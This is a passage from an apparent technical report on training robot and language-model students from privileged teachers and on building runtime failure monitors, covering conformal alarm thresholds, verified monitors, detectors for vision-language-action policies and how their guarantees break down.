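4. The developers reset the teacher to the student's policy, so that it never gets far ahead.

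A second version of the tiger puzzle shows why this helps. The student can no longer listen, and the left door now gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, while the right door still gives 1. Ordinary imitation leads the student to choose at random, for an average reward of 0.75, although always choosing left would average 1. The teacher's actions show which door is correct each time, but not how large the reward is.

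With Guided Policy Optimization, the teacher also starts from a random choice. Because the reward for the left door is larger, the teacher moves further towards left when left is correct than it moves towards right when right is correct. It might choose left 60% of the time when left is correct and 45% of the time when right is correct. The student learns the average, 52.5%, and the next round starts from there. After many rounds the student always chooses left. Li and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, each round changes the student just as reinforcement learning on its own reward would.

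In practice, the method limits how far the teacher can move from the student instead of resetting the teacher completely, and it adds some reinforcement learning for the student. On simulated bodies with noisy sensors and no velocity readings, this version generally did better than a privileged critic, which did better than the version that learned by imitation alone. Methods with a fixed, fully trained teacher performed well on only two of the bodies and got worse quickly as the noise increased. The method can fail when the student's memory is too weak for the task. On a hard card-counting task, a loose limit let the teacher move beyond what the student could follow, and the student never caught up.

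When developers adjust a teacher, reviewers can no longer treat close agreement between teacher and student as evidence that either performs well. A warehouse teacher penalized heavily for disagreeing with its student might drive at 2.0 m/s on every floor. The student would match it, and both would overshoot on slippery floors. Developers who adjust the teacher should therefore also train an unadjusted one as a reference for testing.

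### Language models that learn from a better-informed copy

Developers of language models have recently adopted a similar training method, called on-policy self-distillation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews its use for mathematical reasoning. The teacher and the student start as the same model, but the teacher also receives privileged information, usually a worked solution. The student writes an answer to a problem. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, the teacher computes the probability of every possible token at that position, given the problem, the solution and the student's preceding text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

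The method gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for the whole answer. It also needs much less generated text. In the original experiments, the student wrote one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem and reached similar accuracy to reinforcement learning that generated eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each.

A teacher that can see the solution has little reason to hesitate, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models often use when they begin to reconsider a step or try another approach. The student learns to use these words less, although it will not have the solution after training. Reconsidering is to the student what test-braking is to the warehouse robot. Both take time and can supply missing information, and the teacher needs neither.

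Robert and Qader cite several experiments that found such harm. Kaur and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms for models trained to reason at length, although the same information helped models trained only to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found that students expressed less uncertainty and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Someone checking such a model's reasoning would also find fewer signs of where the model was unsure.

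Average accuracy can hide the damage here too. After Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of the less common approaches that solved others.

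The choice of privileged information seems to matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues had a strong model teach a weaker one and varied the extra information the teacher received. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, students scored 63.0 when the teacher had none, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps. In self-distillation, Kara and Ersoy compared the worked solution with a critique that corrected only the wrong steps in the student's own answer. The critique raised accuracy by 5.3 points more than the worked solution did.

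In their review, Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at deployment. This agrees with results from robotics, but the evidence from language models is recent and narrow. Most of it comes from preprints that were less than six months old when the review appeared and that studied one family of models with at most a few billion parameters. Robert and Qader also note that no study has yet tested whether their explanation can predict which information will do harm.

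### The test before release

Developers can look for an imitation gap directly while they still have the simulator's labels:

1. Choose the hidden variables to test from the list of lost variables, starting with those that the teacher uses or the safety rules mention.
2. Run the teacher and the student from identical starting states, with the same friction, obstacles and random disturbances.
3. Group the runs by the hidden variable and compare the outcomes within each group.
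4. Judge the student by its worst group.

For the warehouse robot, the test might produce this table. The last column is for the student that brakes once as a test.

| Floor | Share of floors | Teacher stops within 1 m | Student at 1.98 m/s | Student that tests the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slippery | 2% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99.8% |

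The two students look almost equally good in the bottom row, but the row for slippery floors shows that one of them never stops in time.

In the drone experiment, according to Messikommer and colleagues, the students trained by ordinary imitation succeeded in some runs because the drone happened to start with its camera facing the obstacles. A success rate of 8% thus combined runs in which the student had the information it needed with runs in which it did not. Grouping the runs by whether the obstacles were in view would have separated the two kinds.

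If the teacher and student both fail on a group of cases, the task may be impossible or the teacher may be poorly trained. If only the student fails, the cause could be missing information, too small a network, or too little training. To tell these apart, the developers can train a copy of the student that receives the hidden variable as an extra input. If the copy succeeds, missing information is the likely cause, and the robot needs a better sensor, a test such as braking, or a more cautious rule. If the copy also fails, the cause is probably the network or the training.

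Rare groups need deliberate sampling. A thousand runs on randomly chosen floors would include only about 20 on slippery floors, and a student that fails on 10% of slippery floors would have a 12% chance of passing all 20. The developers should set the friction themselves and run several hundred stops in each group. If none of 300 stops fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that group is below about 1%. They can still calculate the overall failure rate by weighting each group by its expected share.

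When developers test many groups, at least one will probably look bad by chance. If a student fails in 2% of runs everywhere and they test 20 groups with 50 runs each, there is an 80% chance that at least one group will fail in 6% or more of its runs. They should retest the worst group with new runs before trying to explain its result. They should also test combinations of conditions, because a student may cope with either a slippery floor or a heavy load but not both at once.

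For a continuous variable, the developers can look for the value at which the student starts to fail. At 1.98 m/s, the robot stops within 1 m only if the friction is at least 0.33. At the teacher's cautious speed of 1.2 m/s, a friction of 0.10 is enough. When the friction is between 0.10 and 0.33, the teacher can drive safely but the student cannot.

An overseer can rerun the test in the simulator and add groups that the developers left out. But to sort the robot's stops into the same groups in the warehouse, someone would have to measure the floors. The test also covers only differences that the simulator can represent. If the simulator gives each floor a single friction coefficient, no group will contain a floor that is wet under the left wheels and dry under the right.

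## Building a monitor while simulator labels exist

Even the warehouse student that brakes once as a test overshoots on a tenth of slippery floors, so its developers need a monitor to warn of the remaining failures. They should build it before release, while the simulator can still supply the right answer for every moment of every run. After release, someone has to measure each answer with an instrument.

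### Labelling each moment

To label a moment, developers copy the simulator's state, run the copy forward for a fixed time under the robot's own policy, and record whether the robot breaks the safety rule. They pair this label with the observations up to that moment and train a network on many such pairs to estimate the risk from observations alone. They can then score the network on new runs against the true outcomes. Its accuracy can approach that of the ideal monitor but not exceed it.

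The number of forward runs needed to label a state depends on the simulated world. If the state fixes everything that follows, one run is enough. If a pedestrian might turn either way and the probabilities are unknown, the tutorial *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) counts the state as safe only if every possible continuation is safe. If the simulator does assign probabilities to what happens next, developers repeat the run and use the proportion of runs that fail as the label. Thirty overshoots in 100 runs mean a risk of about 30%, give or take 5 percentage points. Automatic checkers can replace the repeated runs, but some return "unknown", for instance when they find no violation but cannot rule one out. The tutorial treats "unknown" as unsafe.

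An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Suppose the robot is driving at 2.0 m/s on a slippery floor towards a person, and its policy will not brake until 1 m away. The robot needs 2.44 m to stop, so the policy will fail. At 3 m away, braking immediately would still prevent the collision, but at 2 m it would be too late. The simulator can separate these cases if developers run each copied state forward twice, once with the policy and once with immediate braking. A monitor that raises alarms only in the last 2 m would score well at predicting failures but would not prevent any of them.

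### One network or two

*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) compares two ways of training such a monitor. The end-to-end version uses a single network to map recent observations to a verdict of safe or unsafe. The two-step version uses one network to reconstruct the states from the observations and another to classify the reconstructed states. Developers train the two networks separately, using the simulator's exact states, and then together. The joint training adapts the classifier to imperfect reconstructed states, much as further training adapted the two-legged robot's policy to imperfect codes.

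The tests used six small simulated systems. The monitor received only a noisy altitude reading for a helicopter controller with 28 variables, and only a noisy measure of energy for a pendulum balanced on a cart. The researchers trained and tested the monitors on two kinds of data. One had 50,000 short training sequences with independent starting points, and the other had 500,000 overlapping training sequences cut from 5,000 longer runs. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the systems on each kind of data.

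| System | One network, independent | Two-step, independent | One network, overlapping | Two-step, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.3 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Three water tanks | 98.9 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| Enzyme reactions | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Helicopter | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

On independent sequences, the two-step monitor did as well or better, which Cairoli and colleagues attribute to the exact states used in its training. On overlapping sequences, which resemble what a working robot produces, it did worse on the first three systems in the table and on the sixth, a model of a nerve cell (90.4% against 95.0%). Because the overlapping sequences came from so few runs, they may have covered the possible situations poorly. Still, we can't assume that reconstructing the state helps. The stronger argument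 for the two-step design is that an overseer can check its state estimates.

Both monitors can also use a separate rule to reject uncertain verdicts. The rule compares each new case with held-out examples and rejects the verdict if neither possible answer fits them well or if both fit about equally. In 10,000 tests on the pendulum, the two-step monitor missed 91 unsafe cases and raised 66 false alarms. The rule rejected 81 of the misses and 63 of the false alarms, leaving 13 undetected errors. The drawback is that it rejected 10% of all the two-step monitor's verdicts and 27% of the one-network monitor's. Someone must still decide what the robot does when a verdict is rejected, because the rule doesn't improve safety if the robot simply carries on.

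### Taking the highest risk that fits the data

A network doesn't show which situations its training data hardly covered. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* instead first learns a hidden Markov model of the system from simulator runs. Such a model consists of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the observations that each state produces. In this version, every transition probability is an interval, which is wider for states that the simulator visited less often.

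Each interval begins almost completely open and tightens as data arrive. Suppose the probability that a robot leaving a dry aisle enters a slippery one starts at 1% to 99%, with the weight of ten earlier observations. If 5 of the next 100 aisles are slippery, the new limits are

(10 × 0.01 + 5) / 110 = 4.6% and (10 × 0.99 + 5) / 110 = 13.5%

If it had been 50 in 1,000, the limits would be 5.0% and 5.9%.

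The monitor then reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals would give. Suppose the share of slippery floors in the warehouse is between 1% and 4%, and the slip sensor fires in 3% to 10% of brakings on dry floors. After one firing, the probability of a slippery floor could be from 8% to 56%, so the monitor reports 56%. If the values were known to be exactly 2% and 5%, it would report 27%. Developers can also use the gap between the highest and lowest risk to decide where to run more simulations. In one benchmark, a learner that used the gap this way needed about two thirds as many states to produce an equally good monitor.

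If every interval contains the true probability, the monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor would. The intervals converge on the true values as data accumulate, but with limited data they are not guaranteed to contain them. For example, if the true rate of slippery aisles is 6%, a sample of 1,000 aisles would include 50 or fewer slippery ones about one time in ten, and the upper end of the interval would then be just below 6%.

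The benchmarks simulated an aircraft landing near ground vehicles, two robots that might collide, and a game of snakes and ladders. On all but the largest models, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except once, when the learner had not received all the relevant variables. It missed fewer because it was designed to overestimate the risk, which also caused a modest number of extra false alarms. A monitor that used single probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half of the tests on one of the robot models. The neural method of Cairoli and colleagues did much worse than the interval monitor, probably because they designed it for systems without randomness.

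The approach needs a model of manageable size, and developers must list the states and possible transitions themselves. With 2,161 states, learning took about two minutes and each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, during which the warehouse robot travels 4 cm. With 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's. With 21,520 states, learning did not finish within 12 hours.

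### Monitors with a proof

Developers who have a complete model, with exact probabilities, can also prove that a monitor raises the right alarms. The monitors of van der Maas and Junges are finite automata, which switch between a fixed set of states as readings arrive and calculate no probabilities while the system runs. In their icy-road example, where a second icy reading raised the risk from 10% to 59%, the rule "raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row" is correct for an alarm threshold of 25% and up to three readings.

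Larger monitors are built in a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner queries the model for the risk of selected observation sequences and builds an automaton that fits the results. The verifier then searches all sequences up to a chosen length for one that the automaton misclassifies. If it finds one, the learner corrects the automaton and the search repeats. If none exists, the monitor is correct for every sequence up to that length.

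The largest proofs covered about 10²² sequences, far too many to test individually. Van der Maas and Junges also trained monitors with random tests in place of the verifier, using up to 100,000 samples. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting monitor missed alarms it should have raised. This figure is useful to an overseer who receives a monitor that has passed its tests but has no proof.

Proofs take much longer to compute as the sequences get longer. For a road model with only three states, checking a monitor took less than a second for ten readings and about 21 minutes for 25. The proof also doesn't show that the model is right. Even a correct monitor will raise some false alarms. After "dry, icy, icy", 41% of its alarms will concern cars that are still on the road.

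### Training with more than cameras

Robots that handle objects have too many possible states to list, and their monitors usually learn from video. These monitors can also use extra information during training. *RoboMonitor*, published in September 2026, trains in two stages and uses the robot's recorded joint state and commands only in the first. In that stage, a network learns from 25 hours of unlabelled recordings of 12 tasks. It must predict the visual features of a later camera image from the current images, the robot's state and the commands sent in between. It must also infer the commands from the change between images. The state and commands enter through a separate part of the network, which the developers discard afterwards so that the monitor needs only images.

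In the second stage, the monitor learns from a few dozen runs in which people have labeled the current phase of the task, any failure, and the moment of completion. One of the four tasks ran in a simulator, which could generate such labels automatically, but the other three used real robots.

| Labelled runs | Monitor | Correct phase | Failure detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | RoboMonitor | 93.1% | 45.9 |
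| 52 | Robometer | 88.8% | 59.4 |
| 100 | RoboMonitor | 93.6% | 72.0 |
| 100 | Robometer | 91.7% | 67.7 |

Robometer, a model that other researchers had trained to judge robots' progress, received the same labelled runs. The failure score is average precision, which is 100 if every failing moment ranks above every normal one. With 52 labelled runs, RoboMonitor was better than Robometer at recognising the phase but clearly worse at detecting failures, which matters more to an overseer. It became better at detecting failures only with 100 labelled runs. RoboMonitor has an extra network branch that the models it was compared with lack, and the paper reports no version trained without the state and commands, so the comparison does not show how much that information contributed.

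The developers then connected the monitor to a program that starts a recovery routine after each alarm. In 40 trials on a real two-armed robot packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In simulation, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures. It never triggered a recovery by mistake. With only 18 real failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%. Each check took about 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for packing reels. The warehouse robot, however, would travel another 40 cm in that time and overshoot its 1 m limit even on a dry floor.

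### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction can set this threshold from past scores so that an error rate stays within a stated limit. It works however the monitor computes the score.

To limit false alarms, developers collect runs that went well and record the highest score in each. These must be runs on which the monitor did not train. With K safe runs and an allowed false-alarm rate δ, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and set the threshold at position

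(K + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up

With 199 safe runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, because 200 × 0.95 = 190. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds this threshold. If a new safe run resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 scores. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

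The same argument can be used to limit missed failures, but developers need runs that failed. For each one, they record the highest score up to the last moment when an alarm could have helped. With 59 failed runs, the monitor raises an alarm at or above the third-lowest of these scores. It misses a new failure only if that failure's score is among the three lowest of the 60, which has a 3/60, or 5%, chance of happening. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* and tested it on recorded driving, using forecasts of other vehicles' movements to compute the score. The share of missed dangers stayed within the limit, and in many settings fewer than 1% of safe situations caused an alarm.

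The number of failures determines how strictly developers can limit the monitor's miss rate. With N failures, the lowest limit they can enforce without alarming on everything is 1/(N + 1), so a limit of 5% needs at least 19. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe flights of a small drone, which allow a limit as low as 3.8%. Many methods would have to reserve some of these flights for calibration, and reserving ten would raise the lowest possible limit to 9.1%. The paper's method uses all 25 both to build the monitor and to calibrate it. It also uses safe flights, which reduced false alarms without weakening the limit on misses.

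A simulator helps most with collecting failures. If 2% of warehouse runs fail, collecting 59 real failures takes about 3,000 runs, and each failure is a near miss or worse. The simulator can produce them without danger. Developers can make failures as frequent as they like, as long as the mix of failures resembles the one they expect at the warehouse.

The 5% limit is an average over the sets of 59 failures that developers might have collected. If the failures are independent, there is a 43% chance that the threshold from any one set misses more than 5% of future failures, and a 6% chance that it misses more than 10%. An overseer who wants more assurance can ask the developers to use the smallest of the 59 scores instead of the third-smallest. The overseer can then be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, but the monitor will raise more false alarms.

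Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that an individual driver may never experience two misses, while a company with a large fleet could have several at once. They found little clustering in their driving data, but in a warehouse, one badly lit aisle could account for every miss.

### What a threshold cannot fix

A conformal threshold limits the rate of either misses or false alarms, and the quality of the score determines the rate of the other. If the score is pure noise, limiting misses to 5% means raising an alarm on about 95% of safe runs.

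The slip sensor has a milder form of the same problem. After one test-braking, it does not fire on 10% of slippery floors. No threshold can reduce the misses to 5% unless the monitor also raises an alarm when the sensor does not fire, which would mean an alarm on every floor. With two test-brakings, the monitor can raise an alarm if the sensor fires at least once. It then misses 1% of slippery floors and raises a false alarm on 9.75% of dry ones. Better calibration could not have achieved this, because the improvement came from the second test-braking.

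The two limits may require different thresholds. If the 190th safe score is 0.6 and the third failure score is 0.3, any single threshold will violate at least one limit. Developers can choose which limit to keep, or have the robot slow down when the score is between 0.3 and 0.6. Even when both limits hold, most alarms may be false. In 10,000 runs with 200 failures, a monitor with both error rates at 5% raises 190 correct alarms and 490 false ones.

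### How the guarantee breaks

All these calculations assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which is never exactly true because a simulator differs from a real warehouse. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how to allow for a difference of limited size. They use a distance ε which, in its simplest form, is the largest gap between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. An error rate of 5% in the simulator is then at most 5% + ε in reality, so developers calibrate to 5% − ε instead. If ε is 2 percentage points, the threshold for false alarms moves from the 190th to the 194th of the 199 safe scores, and the threshold for misses moves from the third-smallest failure score to the smallest. If ε is 5 points or more, no useful threshold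 remains.

Zhao and colleagues tested a program that predicted whether a simulated F-16 would stay above 60 feet. They calibrated it on 2,000 flights, then increased the random variation in altitude by about a sixth. The predictions were supposed to hold in 80% of flights, and only the version that allowed for the difference between the two sets of flights met that target. However, they had an estimate of ε, the size of that difference. They acknowledge that people often do not know ε in practice, and estimating it for failures requires data from real failures.

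A new version of the policy also breaks the assumption, because it changes both what the robot observes and which situations end badly. Retraining the monitor has a similar effect. When Cairoli and colleagues retrained their monitor on cases where its outputs had been uncertain, the outputs became more reliable, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

The following table shows the possible outcomes for the monitor that raises an alarm if the slip sensor fires in at least one of two test brakings.

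| Situation | False alarms on dry floors | Missed slippery floors | Floors with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 9.75% | 1% | 11.5% |
| Polished floors set the sensor off in 30% of brakings | 51% | 1% | 52% |
| The real sensor detects half of slippery brakings, not 90% | 9.75% | 25% | 11.1% |
| A new policy no longer brakes as a test | 9.75% | 90% | 9.8% |

Without labels, an overseer can see only the last column. The polished floors are easy to detect because alarms become more than four times as frequent. The weak sensor reduces alarms only from about 1,154 to 1,106 over 10,000 floors, which is almost undetectable because chance alone often causes changes of that size. The new policy produces a clear drop, to 975, but a manager could easily mistake it for an improvement. Of these faults, this is the easiest to prevent, because the developers can repeat the calibration in the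 simulator before they release the update. The overseer only has to check that the version numbers of the policy and the monitor match those in the calibration record.

If a monitor can reject its own verdicts, the rejection rate is another sign, and an overseer can track it without labels. When Cairoli and colleagues increased the sensor noise in their water-tank system, accuracy fell and the rejection rate rose. The rejection rate would probably not reveal the weak slip sensor, though, because it is normal for that sensor to be silent.

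Failures that nobody simulated are the hardest to notice, because the first sign of one is an accident report with no alarm before it. Suppose a badly stacked load slides off when the robot brakes on a dry floor. The monitor has learned to respond to slipping wheels, so its score stays low, and none of the 59 calibration failures is similar. If one in ten real failures is of this kind and the monitor misses them all, its overall miss rate is about 14.5% instead of 5%.

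Developers can estimate this weakness in advance by removing one type of failure from the training and calibration data, rebuilding the monitor, and counting how many failures of that type it catches. If it catches 95% of the familiar failures but only 20% of the removed type, the overseer should not expect it to catch many failures of types that nobody anticipated. Detectors calibrated only on successful runs do not depend on a list of failures, but their calibration does not limit how many failures they miss.

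## Detecting failures from the robot's own signals and video

Many robots that handle objects learn from human demonstrations, not in a simulator. Nearly all the demonstrations succeed, so developers have no labelled failures to build a monitor from. The policy is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for VLAs, reports success rates for these models of up to 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones.

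Without labelled failures, a monitor can use four kinds of signal: how unfamiliar the observations are, how much the robot's successive plans disagree, the policy network's activations, and video of the task. All four come from the robot's sensors and cameras, so none can outperform the ideal monitor, and none can tell a slippery aisle from a dry one while the warehouse robot drives at a steady speed. Each signal responds to different traces of failure in the observations.

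### Unfamiliar observations

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that needs only successful runs for training. They tested several scores, and logpZO was the most consistent. For this score, a network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random numbers that follow a standard bell curve. It turns unfamiliar observations into numbers farther from zero. The score is the sum of the squares of the numbers. With three numbers, a familiar observation might become 0.5, −1.0 and 0.8, for a score of 1.9, and an unfamiliar one might become 3, −2 and 4, for a score of 29.

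The normal score varies during a task. It may be higher while the robot grasps an object than while it moves through empty space. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that changes with time:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h(t) is a margin calculated from the same kind of runs using conformal prediction. A constant threshold would have to be above the highest normal peak, so it would miss a moderate rise at a time when the score is usually low.

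The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only in runs that resemble the calibration runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it but miss every failure. Xu and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs with no alarm. Balanced accuracy is 50% for a monitor that never raises an alarm, and also for one that always raises one.

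They tested the detector on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some simulated runs, they shifted the camera by 10 cm partway through. With the best of several scores chosen in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A developer without labelled failures could not know in advance which score would be best. The hardware tests also used only 50 runs, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

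Failure detection got much worse when the real scenes changed. For the folding task, the researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. For the spill, they gave the robot a green towel, though the training data had only white and grey ones. With thresholds set on the familiar scenes, most of the scores flagged most runs, and the share of successful runs without an alarm sometimes fell almost to zero. Even successful runs in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest some should perhaps count as failures.

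Recalibrating on successful runs from the new scene helped, but identifying those runs requires labels that are missing at deployment. An overseer who sees a sudden rise in alarms can therefore tell that something has changed, but not whether the robot is failing more often.

The opposite error occurs when a failure looks familiar. The learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. Such a score could miss a failed grasp in which the gripper closes normally but holds nothing.

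### Disagreement between successive plans

Many of these policies plan a short sequence of movements, execute the first few, and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor can compare the movements they propose for the same moments. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison in a monitor called Sentinel. At each planning step, Sentinel samples many possible plans, measures how far their distribution has moved since the previous step, and adds the result to a running total. A robot may pass an obstacle on either side, but if its plans keep switching between the two, the total becomes high. Sentinel sets its alarm threshold from the totals of successful runs, so its guarantee also covers only false alarms.

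This component, called STAC, detects erratic behaviour. It misses failures in which the robot's successive plans agree, such as standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To detect these failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. The model receives the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the robot is failing. In 2024, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs immediate intervention, whereas an erratic one may hit something.

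In simulated and real tests, the two components together detected more than 97% of failures, 18% more than either did alone. The detection rate does not measure false alarms, so a reviewer should ask for the false-alarm rate on the same tests.

STAC did less well in later comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that it usually raised an alarm only after an average successful run would have ended. It also needed 1.45 seconds per step to sample 256 plans, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) ran six detectors on two VLAs in simulation. STAC was the best of the six at ranking failed runs above successful ones on one VLA, and the worst on the other. Developers who change the policy should therefore test the detector again, even if the tasks stay the same.

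VLA-FAIL compares only plans that the robot has already produced, so it adds almost no extra time. It divides the average difference between two plans for the gripper's position by the range of movement they cover. A 3 cm disagreement scores 0.1 if the planned movement covers 30 cm, but 1 if it covers only 3 cm, because precision matters more in small movements. VLA-FAIL then smooths the score over time so that a single change of plan does not trigger an alarm.

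A second part of VLA-FAIL measures how unusual the activations in the network's last layer are:

d = (f − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − m)

The vector f contains the current activations, m is their average over the training data, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. For a single activation with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average, so d is 3², or 9. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

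The score based on comparing plans worked well when the robot made jerky movements. The score based on activations often worked better when the robot endlessly repeated a failed action or fell back on a default movement that did not suit the scene. On six real tasks with two VLAs, the detector combining both scored between 0.63 and 1.00 at ranking failed runs above successful ones, where 1 is perfect. The detector added only 1–2% to the time the robot needed to compute its actions.

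VLA-FAIL can still miss failures in which a robot smoothly stops too early or ignores part of its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues say that it offers no formal safety guarantee and cannot be the only safeguard for robots working near people.

### Activations inside the policy

A detector can also learn directly which activations accompany failure. The SAFE paper plots a VLA's activations and shows that those from failing runs cluster in the same region, even across different tasks. The SAFE detector is a small network with one or two layers that turns the activations into a failure score. It needs labelled failures for training, but its threshold comes from successful runs.

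The researchers evaluated the score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. In simulation, the version of SAFE that did better on new tasks had an average AUC of 0.78 on them and 0.81 on familiar tasks.

A simulator can supply the labelled failures that SAFE requires. *SAFECAST* (2026) trained a detector of this type in simulation and set its threshold using real runs. This detector outperformed one trained on real runs, which cost more to collect. *SAFECAST* also found that changes in the scene or the wording of the instruction can delay or prevent warnings. Training on altered images and instructions made the detector more reliable under such changes.

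SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, although the robot may have worked normally until the last few seconds. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, instead train a detector by requiring only that its highest score in a failed run exceed its highest score in a successful one. Another training term encourages low scores before the sharpest rise and high scores after it. On a real robot arm handling cubes, SAFE's balanced accuracy fell from 99% on familiar tasks to 80% on new ones, while their detector's fell from 97% to 91%. *FailureSpot* (2026) also aims to find when a failure begins, which matters because a correct alarm can come too late to help.

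Another way to gain time is to assess an action before the robot executes it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) first trains a network to estimate risk from camera images of successful and failed runs. A second network predicts how the planned action will change the first network's internal description of the scene, and the first network's output layer then estimates the risk from that predicted description.

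In one simulated test, ReAP raised its first alarm in failed runs an average of 33% of the way through, counting a missed failure as 100%. The average was 81% for FIPER, a detector that combines measures of how unfamiliar the observations are and how uncertain the next action is. But FIPER had higher balanced accuracy, at 81% compared with 77% for ReAP. Developers may reasonably prefer ReAP despite its lower accuracy if its alarms leave time to act.

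Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use activations without any labelled failures. They take successful runs and label each moment with the share of the run still to come, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear formula then learns to predict this share from the activations. While the robot is working, the monitor computes

score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/T)

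where t is the elapsed time and T is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. A prediction of 60% gives a score of 0.35, which means that the robot is well behind schedule.

They compared the probe with other detectors on 600 simulated runs of a VLA called π0.5, half of which had failed. For the last column of the table, they trained each detector on three tasks and tested it on three others.

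| Detector | Signal | Trained on failures | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | Unfamiliar activations | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| STAC | Disagreement between plans | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SAFE (simpler version) | Activations | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Robometer, as released | Video | Yes | 0.78 | Not tested |
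| Robometer, further trained | Video | Yes | 0.92 | Not tested |

FAIL-Detect understandably did worse on new tasks, since a new task is unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. The progress probe did nearly as well as SAFE, even though it was trained only on successes.

The probe's alarms often came late. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by halfway, and 64% by the end.

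On a real robot arm, the probe's AUC for separating failing moments from normal ones was 0.78 over six tasks. For pouring coffee beans without spilling them, it was 0.26, meaning that failing moments usually scored lower than normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations much. However, the AUC for the same task was 0.84 when they left that task out of the training data. With 20 test runs per task, neither figure is reliable.

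Unlike most internal scores, the progress estimate is something an overseer can compare with the video. But the labels measure only elapsed time, so a robot that works slowly but correctly can trigger an alarm, while one that drops an object and carries on at the normal pace may not.

### Judging the video

A vision-language model can judge any robot's attempt from a recording and an instruction, without access to the policy. Developers already use such verdicts to compare policies, select training data and provide rewards, often treating them as ground truth. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable the verdicts are. It collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated, and kept each source's outcome labels. Three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally. Thirteen detectors then judged whether each completed attempt had succeeded.

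Of the 13 detectors, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B-it at 0.75. The results depended strongly on what the video had to show. Gemma scored 0.95 on one set of tabletop tasks, but no detector exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact, such as fitting parts into a board.

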